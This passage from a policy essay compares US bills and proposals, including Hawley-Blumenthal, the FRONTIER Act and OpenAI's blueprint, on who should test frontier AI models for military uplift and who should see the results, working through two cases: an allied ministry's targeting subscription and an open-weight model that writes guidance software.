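The best reply is to use the broad definition to decide what to test and a much narrower one to decide what to restrict. Testing would take a few developers some time before each release and would not affect the firm that films cyclists. It might also protect civilian work. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that governments unsure of AI's implications for national security may over-regulate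 research to guard against the worst case.

### Who is fit to judge

A developer knows how its model behaves but not what a foreign army can already do, and nobody elected it to decide which armies should become stronger. OpenAI accepts much of this in its blueprint, where it writes that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

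These are good reasons not to leave the whole assessment to companies, but a developer could still do the part it is equipped for. It could measure a hit rate in a simulator, as Anthropic did, and share the result and access to the model with officials who know what particular armies can do, so it would not have to judge any state itself. The objection about standing also applies to what companies do now, since they choose, through usage policies and contracts, which armies to serve. A duty to test would inform those choices without giving companies any new power.

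Musheno's guide describes what the officials could then do. He compares an actor's existing resources to a ladder and the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible to a gate. AI adds rungs, and a state with three guidance engineers starts with fewer than a state with several hundred. He recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish "with and without a model". That comparison would measure uplift directly. But in discussing military systems, he recommends only one test, which is whether human judgment remains meaningful when AI influences decisions. He also accepts that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce military systems or real crises.

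Gupta and Reddie suggest more concrete military tests, which would check whether a system can recognise targets when its sensors are degraded, withstand electronic warfare, and complete a task despite simulated losses. These tests don't include a comparison with people who don't have the model, so the two proposals would work better together. Gupta and Reddie also don't make clear who would design the military tests. When they explain why CAISI should be in charge, they mention its authority to design CBRN and cyber benchmarks but not military ones.

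Giving the job to a government creates a conflict of interest, because its own forces may want the capability it is judging. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill reduces this conflict by giving the job to the Energy Department, which is not the main buyer of targeting software, and by providing for independent assessments where feasible. But the department also builds the country's nuclear warheads, so it still has ties to the armed forces. Other safeguards address influence from industry. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of AI companies, and Gupta and Reddie want evaluators to be independent of the firms they assess. Neither rule would protect a tester from pressure from a defence ministry that wanted a model quickly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that policymakers may also resist regulating alone for fear of losing a strategic advantage.

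In 1983 Congress created an office in the Defense Department to oversee operational tests of weapons. To keep the office independent, Congress separated it from the officials who buy the weapons and had it report to Congress as well as to the secretary. A similar office could test AI models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the existing office's staff by about half in 2025, so a new office would still need political support to stay independent.

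### Who sees the results

Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. Publishing findings about weapon guidance could show a drone team which model to use.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill avoids this by making the tests classified. The developer would get a formal report, and Congress would get a yearly analysis that includes "weaponization potential". But the public might never learn that a company had received a bad report and ignored it.

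In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that the plan would let a developer write its own transparency report and decide what to remove, on grounds broad enough "to absorb almost anything". As a compromise, she suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator. For military tests, the public version could state which abilities the testers examined and whether the developer accepted their recommendations, and the regulator's version could include the scores.

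Khan warns that the government doesn't yet have usable clearances and internal data-sharing arrangements for testing models with classified intelligence, and that creating them could be harder than gathering the intelligence was. Sharing with other governments gets little attention. OpenAI's proposal for trusted channels between democracies seems to come closest of the five to a way of warning a state such as Taiwan that AI models have strengthened its opponent's military.

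### An ally that buys help with targeting

If an allied defence ministry used an ordinary subscription to an American model to translate intercepted calls and suggest targets, neither bill would require anyone to assess what the ministry gained.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the developer would have to join the testing programme before selling access, but the weaponization tests concern adversaries. Some of the results might be relevant, because a model that helps Chinese analysts find people would also help the ally's analysts, but nobody would have to compare them with what the ally could already do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the ministry's officers would provide meaningful human oversight as long as they really chose the targets, so the clause on models that act alone would not apply, even if one strike killed more than 50 people.

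OpenAI's blueprint doesn't include targeting among the risks to evaluate. The blueprint would make more difference if the buyer were the US military, because it would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The military could then use a frontier model only after it had been tested, but the test would not have to measure what the military gained from it.

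Gupta and Reddie's proposal would cover the ally because its definition doesn't exempt friendly states, and CAISI could measure how well the model recognised targets. But the result would feed into export-control thresholds, and export controls are usually looser for allies. Whether a subscription counts as an export is also unsettled. The ministry would probably get the model, but the US government would at least know how capable it was, which may be the right outcome for a lawful army.

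The most informative test would be the comparison in the CSIS guide, in which the ministry would give the model to some of its analysts but not others and count the valid targets and mistakes each group produced. Nobody would have to run this comparison. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight of AI systems that advise on lethal force, even when a person approves each attack, so their criteria would also cover the ministry's system. But they are concerned mainly with failures such as misidentified targets, and a system could pass their checks without anyone measuring how much stronger it made the army.

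Both bills and OpenAI's blueprint call for assessing the model before anyone knows which armies will buy it, so a duty to assess this ally's military gain would have to apply to the sale.

### Open weights that can write guidance software

Suppose an American company plans to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the model's guidance software hits moving vehicles in half of its simulated launches. Any army could download the weights, so limiting the assessment to adversaries would matter much less.

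The Hawley-Blumenthal bill expressly treats an open-source release as deployment. The company would have to take part in the programme before publishing, and hand over the weights if the Energy Department asked for them. Testers could find the guidance ability in time for the company to withhold the model. But the department could only recommend mitigations. The bill penalises companies for refusing to take part, not for releasing a model after a bad result, so this company could publish anyway.

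The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", Crowell & Moring report. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. However, the guidance software would not normally meet the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the secretary could not use the emergency power against it.

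Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its evaluation deadline, for example because it was short of staff. Khan notes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up. She contrasts it with a framework Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. For open weights, only the power to block would help, because a test result or a reversal that came after the weights were public would be too late.

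Gupta and Reddie would require the developer to demonstrate that its release did not "materially increase risk". This is the strictest rule of the five, and the guidance model might fail it unless free models were already about as good. Revised export thresholds would not enforce the rule on published weights, because export controls generally exempt them. Congress would have to narrow that exemption or create a separate power to stop a release.

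These proposals would do little about Chinese open-weight models, which had not reached the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in either bill by October 2026. In CSIS's guide, Musheno recommends preserving the barriers that still matter once a model is public. For drones, that might mean controlling components and helping the threatened side with jamming.

### What Congress might pass

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not moved beyond referral to a committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

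Senate negotiators discussed a broader duty in September. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Courts might have had a role in blocking unsafe models. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean. If "harm" were equally unclear in the law, it could include conventional uplift, although a developer might argue that helping a lawful army is not harm. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

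Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They have promised AI legislation, but Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find common ground on "catastrophic risk" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). If they define that term as California and the FRONTIER Act do, developers will still not have to assess what the ally's subscription or the guidance model's weights add to an army.
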